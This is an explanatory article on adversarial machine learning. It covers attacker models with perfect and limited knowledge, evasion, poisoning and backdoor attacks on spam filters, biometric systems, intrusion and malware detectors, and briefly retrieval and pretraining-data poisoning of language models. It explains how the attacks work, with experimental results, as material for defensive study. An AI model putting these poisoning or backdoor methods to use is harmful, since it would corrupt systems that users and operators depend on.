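# Perfect-Knowledge and Limited-Knowledge Attackers in the Security Evaluation of Machine Learning

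## How learning systems are attacked, and the first classifications of attacks

The security evaluation of machine learning measures how much a learning system degrades under deliberate attack. Researchers first define an attacker model, a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, their knowledge of the system, and which data they can change. They then simulate attacks that fit those assumptions and record the damage. The results depend heavily on how much the attacker is assumed to know. An attacker with perfect knowledge has the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. An attacker with limited knowledge lacks at least the trained parameters, and usually the training data as well.

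This scheme took its present form around 2013 and 2014, but its vocabulary comes from the decade before, when most work concerned spam filters and network intrusion detectors. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the start of the field to 2004. Dalvi and colleagues showed that year, as Lowd and Meek did soon afterwards, that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a simple filter and still leave the email readable.

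### A spam filter and its parts

*Machine Learning Security*, a set of university lectures (Biggio, 2021), uses the example of a spam filter modelled on the open-source filter SpamAssassin. The filter's training data are emails already labelled spam or legitimate. It describes each email by numbers called features, each of which is 1 if a certain word occurs and 0 if it does not. Each word has a weight, and these weights are the filter's parameters, the quantities that training sets. In the example, "buy" has a weight of 1 and "viagra" a weight of 5. The filter adds up the weights of the words it finds and classifies the email as spam if the total exceeds a threshold of 5, so "Buy Viagra!", which scores 6, is spam. The decision function is the rule that turns features into a verdict. Here it is g(x) = w·x − 5, where x is the list of features and w the list of weights, and a positive value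 means spam.

Training is a search for weights that make few mistakes on the labelled emails. The learning algorithm scores mistakes with a loss function, a number that grows as the filter's output moves away from the right answer. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, write the search as a single minimization:

f* = argmin over f of [ Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f) ]

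The sum runs over all training emails x with their labels y, ℓ is the loss, and ρ is a penalty on complicated rules, whose strength is set by λ. Many algorithms search using the loss gradient, a list of slopes, one per weight, that show how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The algorithm moves every weight a small step against its slope, then repeats.

Now the spammer adds two words common in legitimate office mail, "conference" (weight −2) and "meeting" (weight −3). The score drops from 6 to 1 and the message gets through. The spammer has also used a gradient, that of the decision function with respect to the features. For a filter this simple, the gradient is just w, so anyone who knows the weights can see which words to add. An attacker has to calculate the gradient for a neural network, but uses it in the same way.

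Suppose the recipient marks the message as spam and the filter retrains on it. Let the loss be how far the score fell on the wrong side of the threshold, which is 4. The slope of the loss is −1 with respect to the weight of each of the four words present, so a step of 0.5 raises all four weights by 0.5. The same message would now score 3, a little closer to detection. Although the message was written to evade the trained filter, retraining on it also raises the weights of "conference" and "meeting" to −1.5 and −2.5, so any honest email that contains both words scores one point closer to the spam threshold.

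### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

Evasion means changing an input to a trained model so that the model gets it wrong, without changing the model's parameters. Poisoning means changing or adding training data so that the resulting model misbehaves when it is used. A backdoor is hidden behavior that a model learns in training and shows only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. For example, a spam filter with a backdoor would catch spam as usual, except when a message contained a certain otherwise meaningless word.

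NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data, because the trigger has to appear in both the poisoned examples and the input that activates it. NIST traces the first poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures of computer worms. It traces the first backdoor to 2017, when Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to the class they had chosen.

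A 2006 attack by Newsome and colleagues is similar to a backdoor, but it exploits the absence of a pattern rather than its presence. As Barreno and colleagues describe it, the attacker adds irrelevant features to the malicious samples used to train a virus detector. The detector learns to treat these features as necessary signs of a virus, and the attacker then leaves them out of later viruses to evade detection.

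The theory of poisoning predates these experiments. Kearns and Li proved that if a learner must misclassify no more than a fraction ε of new examples, an attacker who controls a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of the training examples can in general prevent it from meeting that limit. For an error limit of 5%, the attacker needs to control about 4.8% of the training examples. NIST lists this work among the early instances of evasion, which seems to be a mistake, since Kearns and Li analysed errors in the training data.

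### Influence, violation and specificity

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues at Berkeley published the first broad classification of attacks in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), sorting them by influence, security violation and specificity. Influence is causative if the attacker alters training through the training data, and exploratory if the attacker only probes or exploits the finished model. The security violation concerns integrity if malicious inputs pass as harmless, and availability if the system makes so many errors that it becomes unusable. Specificity ranges continuously from targeted attacks on one or a few inputs to indiscriminate attacks on a very general class. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), Huang, Joseph and colleagues added privacy violations, in which the attacker uses the system's responses to infer confidential information from the learning process.

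The longer paper of 2010 works through a spam filter example for each combination of influence with integrity or availability:

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | Harmless messages share words with a coming spam campaign, and the filter learns to let those words pass | Spam carries many ordinary words, and the filter learns to block honest mail |
| Exploratory | The spammer misspells telltale words or adds innocent ones | The spammer forges the victim's address as the sender, and bounced messages and angry replies bury the inbox |

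Each has a targeted version, in which the attacker cares about a particular message or inbox, and an indiscriminate version, in which any will do. The exploratory attack on availability differs from the others because the flood of replies does not fool the filter. Barreno and colleagues concede that such attacks on the learning component are uncommon, and suspect that there are easier ways to deny service without touching the training data. Better examples have since appeared, such as the "sponge" attacks Biggio lists, which use inputs that make a neural network consume far more energy than usual.

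Later writers mostly use "poisoning" for causative attacks and "evasion" for exploratory ones, but the terms match only loosely. An attacker who queries a model to extract private data is carrying out an exploratory attack without evading anything. The formal version of the 2010 scheme is also broader than the word "poisoning" suggests. It treats an attack as a game in which the defender chooses a learning algorithm, the attacker chooses procedures for shaping data, and the resulting errors determine how well each side does. In the exploratory game the attacker shapes only the data that the trained model will face, while in the causative game the attacker shapes the training data as well. Backdoor attacks, first published seven years later, fit the causative game without any change to it.

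### Why ordinary testing cannot measure security

Developers normally test a classifier by training it on part of their labelled data and counting its errors on the rest. Cross-validation repeats this with a different part held out each time. Both methods assume stationarity, meaning that future data will follow the same distribution as the data in hand. Attackers have a strong incentive to violate this assumption. In the survey *SoK*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) trace most attacks to a deliberate change in the distribution, made either in training or in use. They add that test accuracy estimates an average, so a model can score very well and still be wrong almost everywhere that data are rare. A spammer can deliberately write messages that fall in those regions.

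In 2008, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, showed that an attacker with access to 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, another open-source filter, useless. In their dictionary attack, the attacker sends spam full of ordinary words, and the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam. Barreno and colleagues give figures for inboxes of about 1,000 messages, where 1% is around ten emails. Without an attack, the filter recognized 97% of legitimate mail. This fell to 66% when the attacker's word list was a standard English dictionary, to 47% with a list from the Usenet discussion groups, and to 4.6% in an idealized attack that covered every possible word. The share of spam that the filter caught rose from 80% to at least 98%, so the filter would have seemed to improve to an administrator who watched only that number.

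Retesting the filter on clean mail would expose this damage, and NIST notes that standard performance metrics usually reveal poisoning aimed at availability. But such a test comes after the attack and predicts nothing about the next one. Even after the attack, it may miss the damage if the attack was targeted. The Berkeley group turned ordinary testing into a defence that trains the filter with and without each new message and discards the message if accuracy drops. This defence removed every dictionary email but did far worse against a "focused" attack, in which the attacker guesses some of the words in one future email and poisons only those. It discarded 7% of the attack messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the words, and 25% when the attacker had all of them. The group thought this was probably because the targeted email need not resemble anything in the test set.

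Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) conclude in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* that resampling past data cannot measure a classifier's security, because nobody can predict from those data how many attacks, or which kinds, the classifier will face.

### Secrecy and Kerckhoffs's principle

One response is to hide the details of the system. Engineers call this security by obscurity, and it protects the system only until an attacker finds out how it works. Security by design instead requires a system to withstand attackers who do find out. The best-known statement of this idea is Kerckhoffs's principle, from cryptography. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) defines it as the principle that a cipher system's security must lie only in the choice of its keys, and that designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge. Auguste Kerckhoffs,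 a Dutch linguist, published it in 1883 as the second of six requirements for military ciphers. Claude Shannon later shortened it to "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas reads a broader rule into Kerckhoffs's list, that every secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few of them and they should be easy to replace.

This is awkward to apply to machine learning, because a spam filter has nothing that quite corresponds to a key. The trained weights come closest, but they depend on data that outsiders partly know and partly supply, and replacing them requires retraining. Huang and colleagues argued that designers should assume the attacker knows the learning algorithm. In their view, features may be hard to keep secret, since many are in common use and an attacker can often approximate the rest, and training data are easier to protect, although a spammer who sends mail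 to a filter already knows some of what it will learn from. In their 2006 paper, Barreno and colleagues had also treated the algorithm as common knowledge, yet they proposed information hiding as a defence against every type of exploratory attack. They admitted that it was unclear how much keeping the training set secret would help.

The usual approach to security is reactive, with designers responding to attacks that have already happened. Biggio and Roli illustrate this with image spam. Around 2005 spammers moved their text into pictures, which filters did not read. Designers responded with signatures of known spam images and with software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers then obscured the text with noise, much as websites do to keep out bots, and designers turned to visual features of the images themselves. Under security by design, a proactive designer instead simulates attacks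 before release and fixes the weaknesses they expose. To do this, the designer has to decide what the simulated attacker knows.

### What the early schemes left open about knowledge

None of the three axes covers what the attacker knows. The 2010 paper assumes that the attacker knows the training algorithm and in many cases something about the training set, and calls the rest "setting specific". Individual studies varied the attacker's information, each in its own way. In the focused attack on SpamBayes, again with 1% of the training messages poisoned, 78% of the target emails were still classified as legitimate when the attacker had guessed a tenth of their words. The share fell to 30% at three tenths of the words, 5.8% at half and zero at nine tenths.

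Huang and colleagues compared three attackers against a detector of unusual network traffic. Each added junk traffic during training so that the detector would miss a later flood. The first knew nothing about the traffic, the second could see the volume on a single compromised link, and the third knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic. No real attacker could know this much, but the researchers used the third case to find the limit of the method. The second attacker increased the share of floods that escaped detection from 3.67% to 28% by raising average traffic by 10%.

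The 2006 paper by Barreno and colleagues analyses a detector that accepts any data point within a fixed distance of the average of its training data and keeps retraining on the points it accepts. The attacker wants to shift the accepted region until it includes a forbidden point. The paper considers an extreme case, in which the attacker knows the algorithm, the features and the detector's current state, and supplies all the new data. Even so, the attacker needs at least N(e^D − 1) points, where N is the initial number of honest points and D is the distance the region must move, measured in radii of the region. With 1,000 honest points and a distance of two radii, the attacker needs at least roughly 6,400 points.

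Biggio and colleagues judged that earlier work had discussed the attacker's knowledge only qualitatively, mostly according to the application at hand. This is slightly unfair, since some experiments had quantified it, but they used no common unit. The share of an email's words that an attacker guesses cannot be compared with a view of one network link, and neither helps to compare an attacker who has a filter's training data but not its algorithm with one who has the algorithm but not the data. The 2006 paper had ended with open problems, including whether all exploratory attacks become trivial for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, and which attacks remain possible for an attacker with none.

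## The attacker model of 2014: goal, knowledge and capability

In their 2014 paper, Biggio and colleagues proposed a single set of terms for attacker models that would work for any classifier. They took the types of attack from the Berkeley classification, and the idea of writing the goal as a quantity to optimize from Laskov and Kloft. Their scheme gave every assumption a fixed place, so that readers could compare two studies item by item. It covers attacks on the data that a classifier processes. *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack* (Roli, Biggio and Fumera, 2013), a short summary of the scheme, excludes attacks on physical equipment such as sensors.

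### The goal

The attacker's goal is an objective function, a quantity the attacker tries to maximize or minimize. It depends on the security violation the attacker wants (integrity, availability or privacy) and on how targeted the attack is. In an indiscriminate integrity attack, the quantity might be the share of malicious samples that the classifier lets through. In a targeted privacy attack, the attacker might try to recover one user's fingerprint data from a recognition system with as few queries as possible.

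A spammer could aim for any score just under the filter's threshold, but a designer could defeat that attack by lowering the threshold a little. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) therefore assumes a smarter attacker who seeks the lowest possible score, so that the classifier errs with the greatest confidence. Biggio and Roli later distinguished attackers who want one particular wrong answer from those who will accept any wrong answer. This distinction makes no difference for a spam filter, which has only two answers.

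### The knowledge items

The scheme divides the attacker's knowledge into five items:

- k.i: the training data
- k.ii: the features
- k.iii: the learning algorithm and the kind of decision function it produces, such as a linear one
- k.iv: the decision function itself, with its trained parameters
- k.v: any feedback from the classifier, such as the labels it gives to emails the attacker sends as a test

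Roli and colleagues match these kinds of knowledge to the steps of building and using a classifier: collecting data, extracting features, choosing a model, training it and using it. The attacker may have all, part or none of each kind. In the spam filter described earlier, an attacker with k.iii knows that the filter adds up word weights, and an attacker with k.iv also knows that "viagra" has a weight of 5.

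With this list, a designer can distinguish an attacker who has the training data but not the algorithm from one who has the algorithm but not the data. The list does not rank the two, so finding out which is more dangerous takes an experiment. The items are also not independent, since an attacker who has the first three in full can often obtain the fourth by running the training again.

Biggio and colleagues ask designers to be realistic about what they can keep secret from the attacker and to assume as little secrecy as possible. According to the chapter on support vector machines, designers often assume in practice that the attacker knows at least the features and the learning algorithm. Relying on the secrecy of even these would be security by obscurity.

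Later writers treated feedback differently, because it is both something the attacker learns and something the attacker must be able to obtain. Biggio and Roli write the attacker's knowledge as θ = (D, X, f, w), for the training data, features, algorithm and parameters. They leave feedback out of the formula and treat it as a way to label substitute data or refine a substitute model. NIST lists query access among the attacker's capabilities. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) added to the list whether the attacker knows in advance which inputs the model should get wrong. They found that some attacks depend on this knowledge, although earlier work had not listed it.

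### Capability and the resulting attack

Capability has four items, which together describe the attacker's control over the data:

- c.i: whether the attacker can influence training data or only test data
- c.ii: whether the attacker can change the class priors, meaning the proportions of legitimate and malicious samples, and by how much
- c.iii: how many samples of each class the attacker controls, and which ones
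- c.iv: which features the attacker can change, and how far

The last item includes the practical constraints of each application. A malicious program must still work after the attacker disguises it, and some features cannot change independently.

From the goal, the knowledge and the capability, the designer derives an attack strategy. It specifies how the class proportions change (a.i), what fraction of each class the attacker manipulates (a.ii) and how the features of those samples change (a.iii). Biggio and Roli later condensed the whole derivation into one line:

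D* ∈ argmax over D′ in Φ(D) of A(D′, θ)

Here D is the set of samples the attacker starts with, and Φ(D) contains every modified version of it that the attacker's capability allows. A is the objective function, and θ is the attacker's knowledge. The attacker uses θ to estimate A and picks D*, the version in Φ(D) with the highest estimate.

Researchers still describe attackers by goal, knowledge and capability. *ToxicRAG* (2026) studies attacks on language models that look up documents before answering. The attacker's goal is to make the model give a chosen wrong answer to each of several chosen questions. The attacker does not use the parameters of the language model or the search component, and can add one document per question but cannot edit or delete existing ones. The setting counts as black-box but not "knowledge-free", because the attacker knows the questions and has another language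 model to write with.

### Modelling the data under attack

Biggio and colleagues keep the stationarity assumption of ordinary testing for the samples that the attacker leaves alone and drop it for the rest. Let X stand for a sample's features and Y for its class, either L (legitimate) or M (malicious). Let A be true (T) if the attacker has manipulated the sample and false (F) if not. The distribution of features within a class is then a mixture:

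p(X|Y) = p(X|Y, A=T) · p(A=T|Y) + p(X|Y, A=F) · p(A=F|Y)

The factor p(A=T|Y) is the share of samples in class Y that the attacker has manipulated. The distribution of the untouched samples, p(X|Y, A=F), equals the distribution in the data the designer has already collected, so only the manipulated samples need a new model. The designer writes one mixture for the training data and another for the test data. Evasion changes only the test mixture, while poisoning changes the training mixture and sometimes the test mixture as well.

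Suppose that half of all email is spam and that the attacker rewrites a fifth of the spam. A test set of 10,000 emails should then contain about 5,000 legitimate emails, 4,000 ordinary spam emails and 1,000 rewritten ones. To build it, the designer chooses a class at random in the right proportions, randomly decides whether the attacker has manipulated the sample, and picks a sample from the matching pool, repeating these steps until the set is large enough. A formula rarely describes the manipulated samples, so the designer simulates attacks using whatever technique suits the application. In some poisoning attacks, each new sample depends on the training set so far, so the designer has to add the attack samples one at a time, after the untouched data.

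An evaluation has four steps. The designer defines the attack scenario item by item, translates it into the distributions above, and builds training and test sets from those distributions. The designer then trains the classifier on the training set and measures its performance on the test set, as in ordinary testing. The support vector machine chapter adds that the designer should, where necessary, repeat the evaluation for attackers with other levels of knowledge or capability.

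### Three applications

Biggio and colleagues tried the scheme on a spam filter, a biometric system that checks a face and a fingerprint, and a detector of network intrusions. Their assumptions were as follows:

| | Spam filtering | Biometric authentication | Intrusion detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get as much spam as possible past the filter | Pass as a particular user | Get as many intrusions as possible past the detector |
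| k.i: training data | Not relevant | Identity of the targeted user | Unknown |
| k.ii: features | Known | Known (which traits the system checks) | Known |
| k.iii: algorithm and kind of decision function | Known | Unknown | Known (a one-class classifier) |
| k.iv: trained parameters | Known | Unknown | Unknown |
| k.v: feedback | Not relevant | None | None |
| Data under attack | Every spam email in the test set | One trait of every impostor in the test set | Packets added to the training set |
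| Limit on the attack | A maximum number of words per email | One faked trait, but a perfect fake | At most half of the training set |

Two entries for spam filtering read "not relevant" because an attacker who already has the filter's weights learns nothing more from its training data or its responses. The entry for k.i under biometrics is questionable, because an attacker who knows whom to impersonate does not necessarily know the data the system stored on that user at enrolment. All three attacks aim at integrity, so the paper has no worked example of an attack on availability or privacy.

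### Spam filtering and the security evaluation curve

The first experiment concerned a common design decision, the choice of a learning algorithm and a vocabulary size. The algorithm was either the support vector machine or logistic regression. Both produce filters of the kind described earlier, but they find the word weights in different ways. The vocabulary had 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words. Biggio and colleagues trained each of the eight possible filters on 10,000 emails from a public collection and tested it on the next 10,000 in order of arrival.

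The attacker can disguise words that suggest spam and insert words that suggest legitimate mail, up to a maximum of n_max changes per email. With x for the original email and x′ for the altered one, the best attack solves this problem:

minimize Σ wᵢx′ᵢ subject to Σ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ n_max

Each feature is 1 or 0, so the second sum counts the changed words. The attacker goes through the words in order of absolute weight, largest first, and makes every change that lowers the score until it reaches the limit on changes. In the earlier example, "Buy Viagra!" had a score of 6 against a threshold of 5. With one change allowed, the attacker disguises "viagra" and the score falls to 1, which is below the threshold. A second change adds "meeting" and lowers the score to −2, and a third adds "conference" and lowers it to −4.

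Because blocking legitimate email does more harm than letting spam through, the researchers considered only settings that block at most 10% of legitimate emails. They plotted the share of spam caught against the share of legitimate email blocked, and scored each filter by the area under this curve, which could be at most 0.1. Without an attack, the eight filters scored nearly the same, and a designer using ordinary tests could have picked any of them. Their scores diverged as n_max rose, and the logistic regression filter with 20,000 words did better than the other seven at every level of attack. All eight eventually failed completely, letting through every spam email in the test set, at some point between 30 and 50 changed words.

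A likely reason for the differences is that some filters spread their weights more evenly than others. If a few words carry most of the weight in a decision, a few changes reverse it. Biggio and Roli note that researchers had proposed more even weights as a defence for this reason before 2010.

The researchers got the figure of 30 to 50 words by changing the lists of features, not the emails themselves. The attacker could disguise or insert any word, even if the altered message no longer advertised anything. A real spammer who wants readers to understand the offer has fewer options, so the filters might withstand more word changes than the experiment suggests. However, the attack solves the stated problem exactly, so no other attack limited to the same number of word changes could lower a spam email's score further.

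Biggio and Roli use the term "security evaluation curve" for a plot of performance against attack strength. Strength can be the number of words changed, the size of the alteration to an image, or the share of the training data that is poisoned (the poison rate). At zero strength, the curve gives the result of an ordinary test. The rest of the curve shows whether performance declines gradually or collapses as the attack gets stronger. The curves of two classifiers may cross, in which case the one that is more accurate on clean data performs worse once the attack is strong enough.

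Testing a defence against attacks of only one strength can give a misleading idea of how well it works. Biggio and Roli report an experiment on the vision system of a humanoid robot, iCub, which had to recognize 28 objects. One version had a defence that rejected images too unlike anything in training. The defence helped against small alterations but stopped working against larger ones, because in the network's deeper layers the altered images had become indistinguishable from images of the object the attacker wanted the system to recognize.

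Researchers who study evasion still debate how to report attack results. According to *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), many studies report only an attack's success rate at one fixed size of alteration, or the median size it needs, and these figures are hard to compare across studies. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) says the full curve of results against alteration size should be the main tool for evaluating robustness. In poisoning, *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests models that make predictions from tables of data at seven poison rates from 0 to 20%, with five runs at each.

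However, the attacker's knowledge is fixed along each curve. To measure its effect, a designer has to draw a second curve for an attacker with different knowledge and compare the two. Biggio and Roli recommend varying knowledge as well, but the spam experiment includes only an attacker who knows all the weights.

### Biometric authentication and the perfect fake

Systems that check two biometric traits are thought to be harder to fool because an impostor would have to fake both. Biggio and colleagues tested this assumption with a public set of face and fingerprint scores for 517 people. Such a system compares the user's face and fingerprint with the stored records of the person the user claims to be, which gives two similarity scores. It then calculates how likely this pair of scores would be for the genuine user and for an impostor, and admits the user if the ratio of the first likelihood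 to the second exceeds a threshold.

The simulated impostor knows whom to impersonate and which two traits the system checks, and can fake one of them. Making hundreds of fake fingers and faces would have been laborious, so the researchers assumed perfect fakes, which score as well as the real trait. They replaced the impostor's score for the faked trait with a genuine user's score and left the score for the other trait unchanged.

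At a threshold that admits 90% of genuine users, the system admitted 0.1% of impostors without an attack, about 10% with a perfect fake face, and about 70% with a perfect fake fingerprint. The fingerprint attack presumably worked better because the system relied more heavily on the fingerprint score. In this scenario, checking a second trait gives much less protection than designers had believed.

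The attacker here does not know the decision function and gets no feedback, and so counts as weak on the knowledge items. What makes the attacker strong is the assumed capability to make a perfect copy of someone's fingerprint. This requires detailed information about that finger, which is not among the five knowledge items. Biggio and colleagues acknowledged that the assumption might be too pessimistic and were already working on a more realistic one.

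The group's later measurements confirmed the doubt. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, examined the scores of real fakes: fingers cast in silicone, gelatin, latex and other materials, and faces in the form of photographs and masks. The scores lay between those of ordinary impostors and those of genuine users. The researchers described them with the formula

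S_fake = α · S_genuine + (1 − α) · S_impostor

where α varies from one fake to the next. If α is always 1, the fakes are perfect, and if it is always 0, they achieve nothing. The average α for fingerprints ranged from 0.08 to 0.40, depending on the material, even though the people whose prints they copied had cooperated. Faces varied more. The average was 0.38 for masks and for photographs obtained without the person's help, and between 0.78 and 0.91 for photographs taken with it.

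The 2016 experiments also tested physical fakes against a system that combined the two scores as the 2014 system did. At a threshold that rejected 2% of genuine users, it admitted 37.8% of impostors with a fake fingerprint, 3.1% of those with a fake face and almost none of those without a fake. These figures are not directly comparable with the 70% and 10% from 2014, because the sensors, people and thresholds differed. They still support the original conclusion about fingerprints, since one imperfect fake was often enough, but they suggest that fake faces are less dangerous than the 2014 figures indicated.

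Assuming the worst case can also lead to a worse design. Other researchers had devised a rule for combining the scores that was meant to resist perfect fakes. In the 2016 tests, it admitted 49.8% of impostors using fake fingerprints that people had actually made, more than the ordinary rule did. The results varied by more than 20 percentage points between runs, so this difference is uncertain, but the rule showed no benefit against these fakes.

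### Intrusion detection: poisoning without the trained model

Only the third experiment involves poisoning. The detector is a one-class classifier, which learns from normal traffic alone and raises an alarm at anything too different from it. It represents each network packet by the frequencies of the 256 possible byte values in the packet's contents. Because normal traffic changes over time, such detectors retrain periodically on traffic collected in operation, which nobody labels by hand. An attacker who sends suitable packets during the collection can therefore influence what the detector classifies as normal.

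Biggio and colleagues assumed that this attacker knows the features and knows that the detector is a one-class classifier, but does not have the training data or the trained parameters and gets no feedback. The attacker plans to make a later intrusion look normal by adding harmless packets with the same byte frequencies as the intrusion. Because these packets do no damage, a conventional filter that looks for known intrusions should not remove them.

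The researchers used 20,000 normal packets from one day of a web server's traffic for training. For testing they used 20,000 from the next day and 205 packets from real intrusions. They compared two settings of a parameter called γ, which controls how quickly the detector's measure of similarity declines with distance. The similarity of two packets x and x′ is

k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²)

where ‖x − x′‖² is the squared distance between their features. For example, two packets at a squared distance of 10 have a similarity of 0.90 if γ is 0.01, but less than 0.01 if γ is 0.5.

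Without poison, the detector with γ = 0.5 performed slightly better, so a designer relying on ordinary tests would have chosen it. Under attack, its performance fell steeply, and it was already the worse of the two at a poison rate of about 1%. The detector with γ = 0.01 was almost unaffected until the rate passed 30%, and then declined only slightly. The training set began with 20,000 normal packets, so 1% is about 200 added packets and 30% is about 8,600.

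The cause is the shape of the decision function. The detector adds up a packet's weighted similarities to the training packets and treats it as normal if the total is high enough. With a large γ, each training packet raises the total only for packets close to it, so a poisoned packet creates a narrow peak exactly where the attacker's intrusions will be. With a small γ, every training packet influences a wide area, and the many genuine packets outweigh the poisoned ones.

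Biggio and colleagues recommend the smaller γ unless the designer thinks an attacker could not realistically supply more than 1% of the training data. An attacker can easily send 200 packets to a web server. Getting them into the sample that the detector trains on may be harder, but the experiment assumes that the attacker succeeds.

So the paper that formalized the scheme already contained a poisoning attack by someone with no access to the trained model. The attacker does not need a surrogate, a substitute model to practise on, and only has to imitate the intrusions they already plan to use. In the spam experiment, the attacker has to know the weights to find the best words to change. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) similarly assumes an attacker with no access to a language model's training code, data or weights.

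The attacker still needs to know the features. Harmless packets with the right byte frequencies work because the detector looks only at byte frequencies. If it also considered byte order, the same packets might not resemble the intrusion. The attacker also knows which inputs the detector should miss, a kind of knowledge that Cinà and colleagues later added to the list. The researchers made the poison from the same 205 intrusion packets they used in the test. The results therefore apply to intrusions the attacker had ready when the poisoning began, and don't show whether poison made from one intrusion would hide a different one.

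The paper also calls for an optimal attack strategy, but only the spam experiment derives one mathematically. For the intrusion detector, the researchers argue from intuition that copying the byte frequencies is the attacker's best choice. That is plausible, but an attacker with the training data and parameters might have found more effective packets. If so, the steadier detector would fail at a lower poison rate than the experiment suggests.

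### An early comparison of knowledge levels

None of the three experiments compares the same attack under perfect and limited knowledge, but Roli and colleagues give a small example of this comparison. A face recognition system stores the average of five images of each user. To keep up with changes in appearance, it replaces old images with new ones that closely match the average. An attacker can exploit this by submitting a series of fake faces that gradually shift the stored average from the victim's face to the attacker's own. The attacker with perfect knowledge knows the stored average, the features, the algorithm and the thresholds. The attacker with limited knowledge does not know the stored average and starts from another picture of the victim that is similar enough for the system to accept.

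Both the perfect-knowledge and limited-knowledge attackers succeeded, but the limited-knowledge attacker needed more fake faces. About halfway through the series of fake faces, the system was already likely to accept the attacker as the victim, and it increasingly rejected the real victim. The published curves come from a single attacker-victim pair, so the size of the difference between the two attackers may not hold for other pairs.

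### The limits that the authors state

Biggio and colleagues regard dependence on the data as an inherent limit of the method, because the evaluation is empirical. The thresholds of 1% and 30% come from one web server's traffic in 2006 and two values of γ, and another server might give different ones. A mathematical analysis could in principle give more general results, but it needs a complete model of the problem and of the attacker's behaviour, which is very hard to build for a real application.

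The scheme's other limit is that it offers only high-level guidelines for simulating attacks, because it has to fit every application. Item c.iv requires the designer to state how far an attacker can change each feature, but the scheme does not specify how closely a latex finger matches a real one, which a designer of biometric systems needs to know. Establishing this took years of separate measurements, and until they were available the evaluation rested on an assumption that proved too pessimistic.

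The chapter on support vector machines adds that a simulation does not account for aspects of the attacker that are unknown or that change. The 2016 biometric study partly addresses this. Biggio and colleagues varied α over its whole range rather than testing only known fakes, which gave a band of possible results instead of a single curve. They then tested two newer collections of fake faces and fingerprints that they had not used to build the model, and the results fell almost entirely within the predicted bands. This works for biometrics because even an unfamiliar fake affects the system only through a similarity score, which normally lies between an ordinary impostor's and the real user's.

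## Perfect knowledge as the standard worst case, and the objection that real attackers lack it

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) ran the same attack on a detector of malicious PDF files, both with and without access to the trained model. They called the two attackers "perfect knowledge" and "limited knowledge". Perfect knowledge has since become the usual worst case for testing a classifier, but critics object that hardly any real attacker has it.

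### The two attackers of 2013

Both attackers start with a malicious sample x⁰ and want a trained classifier to accept it as legitimate. The classifier gives every sample a score g(x), which is negative for samples it considers legitimate. Let d(x, x⁰) be the distance between the altered sample x and the original, measured for example in changed words. The attacker with perfect knowledge knows the features, the type of classifier and the trained model, and can therefore calculate g for any sample. This attacker solves the problem

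minimize g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where d_max is the attack strength. The spammer who may change at most n_max words is a special case.

This definition leaves out the training data. An evader who can calculate g does not need them, but a poisoner would, because poisoning works through retraining. Later definitions are broader, such as the one in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017), which counts the training data as part of perfect knowledge.

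The attacker with limited knowledge knows the features and the type of classifier but has neither the trained model nor its training data, so they cannot calculate g. Instead, they collect surrogate data from a similar source, for example by recording network traffic or gathering emails elsewhere, and train a surrogate classifier on it. They then minimize the surrogate's score ĝ(x) within the same limit d_max, hoping that whatever lowers ĝ also lowers g.

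The surrogate model should reproduce the target's mistakes as well as its correct answers, so an attacker who can get feedback from the target labels the surrogate's training data with the target's own classifications. A spammer can get these by opening an account with a public email provider, as Biggio and colleagues point out in their 2014 chapter on support vector machines. Without feedback, the attacker has to use the true labels, which work about as well if the target is accurate.

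Earlier researchers also studied attackers who could query a classifier, but those attackers used the answers to search directly for an input that would evade it. These search methods applied only to linear classifiers and others with similarly simple boundaries. An attacker with a surrogate can study a model offline, and the surrogate method applies to any classifier whose score has a gradient.

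The attack is a gradient search like the one used in training, except that the attacker changes the sample's features instead of the model's weights. The search stops when the score no longer falls. If a step goes beyond d_max, the attacker moves the sample back to the limit. For a linear filter, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the best features to change are always the same. For a neural network, or a support vector machine that compares samples by similarity, the gradient depends on the sample, so the attacker has to recalculate it after each step.

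### The PDF malware experiment

A PDF file is made up of objects such as pages and scripts, and keywords in the file mark each object's type. The detector's features were the number of times each of about 100 keywords occurred. Removing an object can corrupt a file, but adding one is fairly easy, so the researchers let the attacker only increase the counts, by adding at most d_max keywords.

Biggio and colleagues used 500 malicious files from a public collection and 500 harmless ones from the web. They made five random splits of the files into training and test sets of 500 each, and averaged the results. They set each detector's threshold so that it blocked 0.5% of harmless files, then measured the share of malicious files it missed as d_max rose from 0 to 50. The limited-knowledge attacker had only 100 files, labelled with the target's classifications. The researchers trained five surrogates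 for each target.

With perfect knowledge, the attacker almost always evaded the linear support vector machine after adding 5 to 10 keywords. The attack raised the count of the keyword with the most favourable weight to the maximum allowed, then moved on to the next. Evading support vector machines that compare files by similarity took more added keywords. With limited knowledge, the attacker succeeded only slightly less often, even though the surrogate learned from just 100 files. Training the surrogate on the true labels instead of the target's labels gave similar results, because the target classified almost every file correctly.

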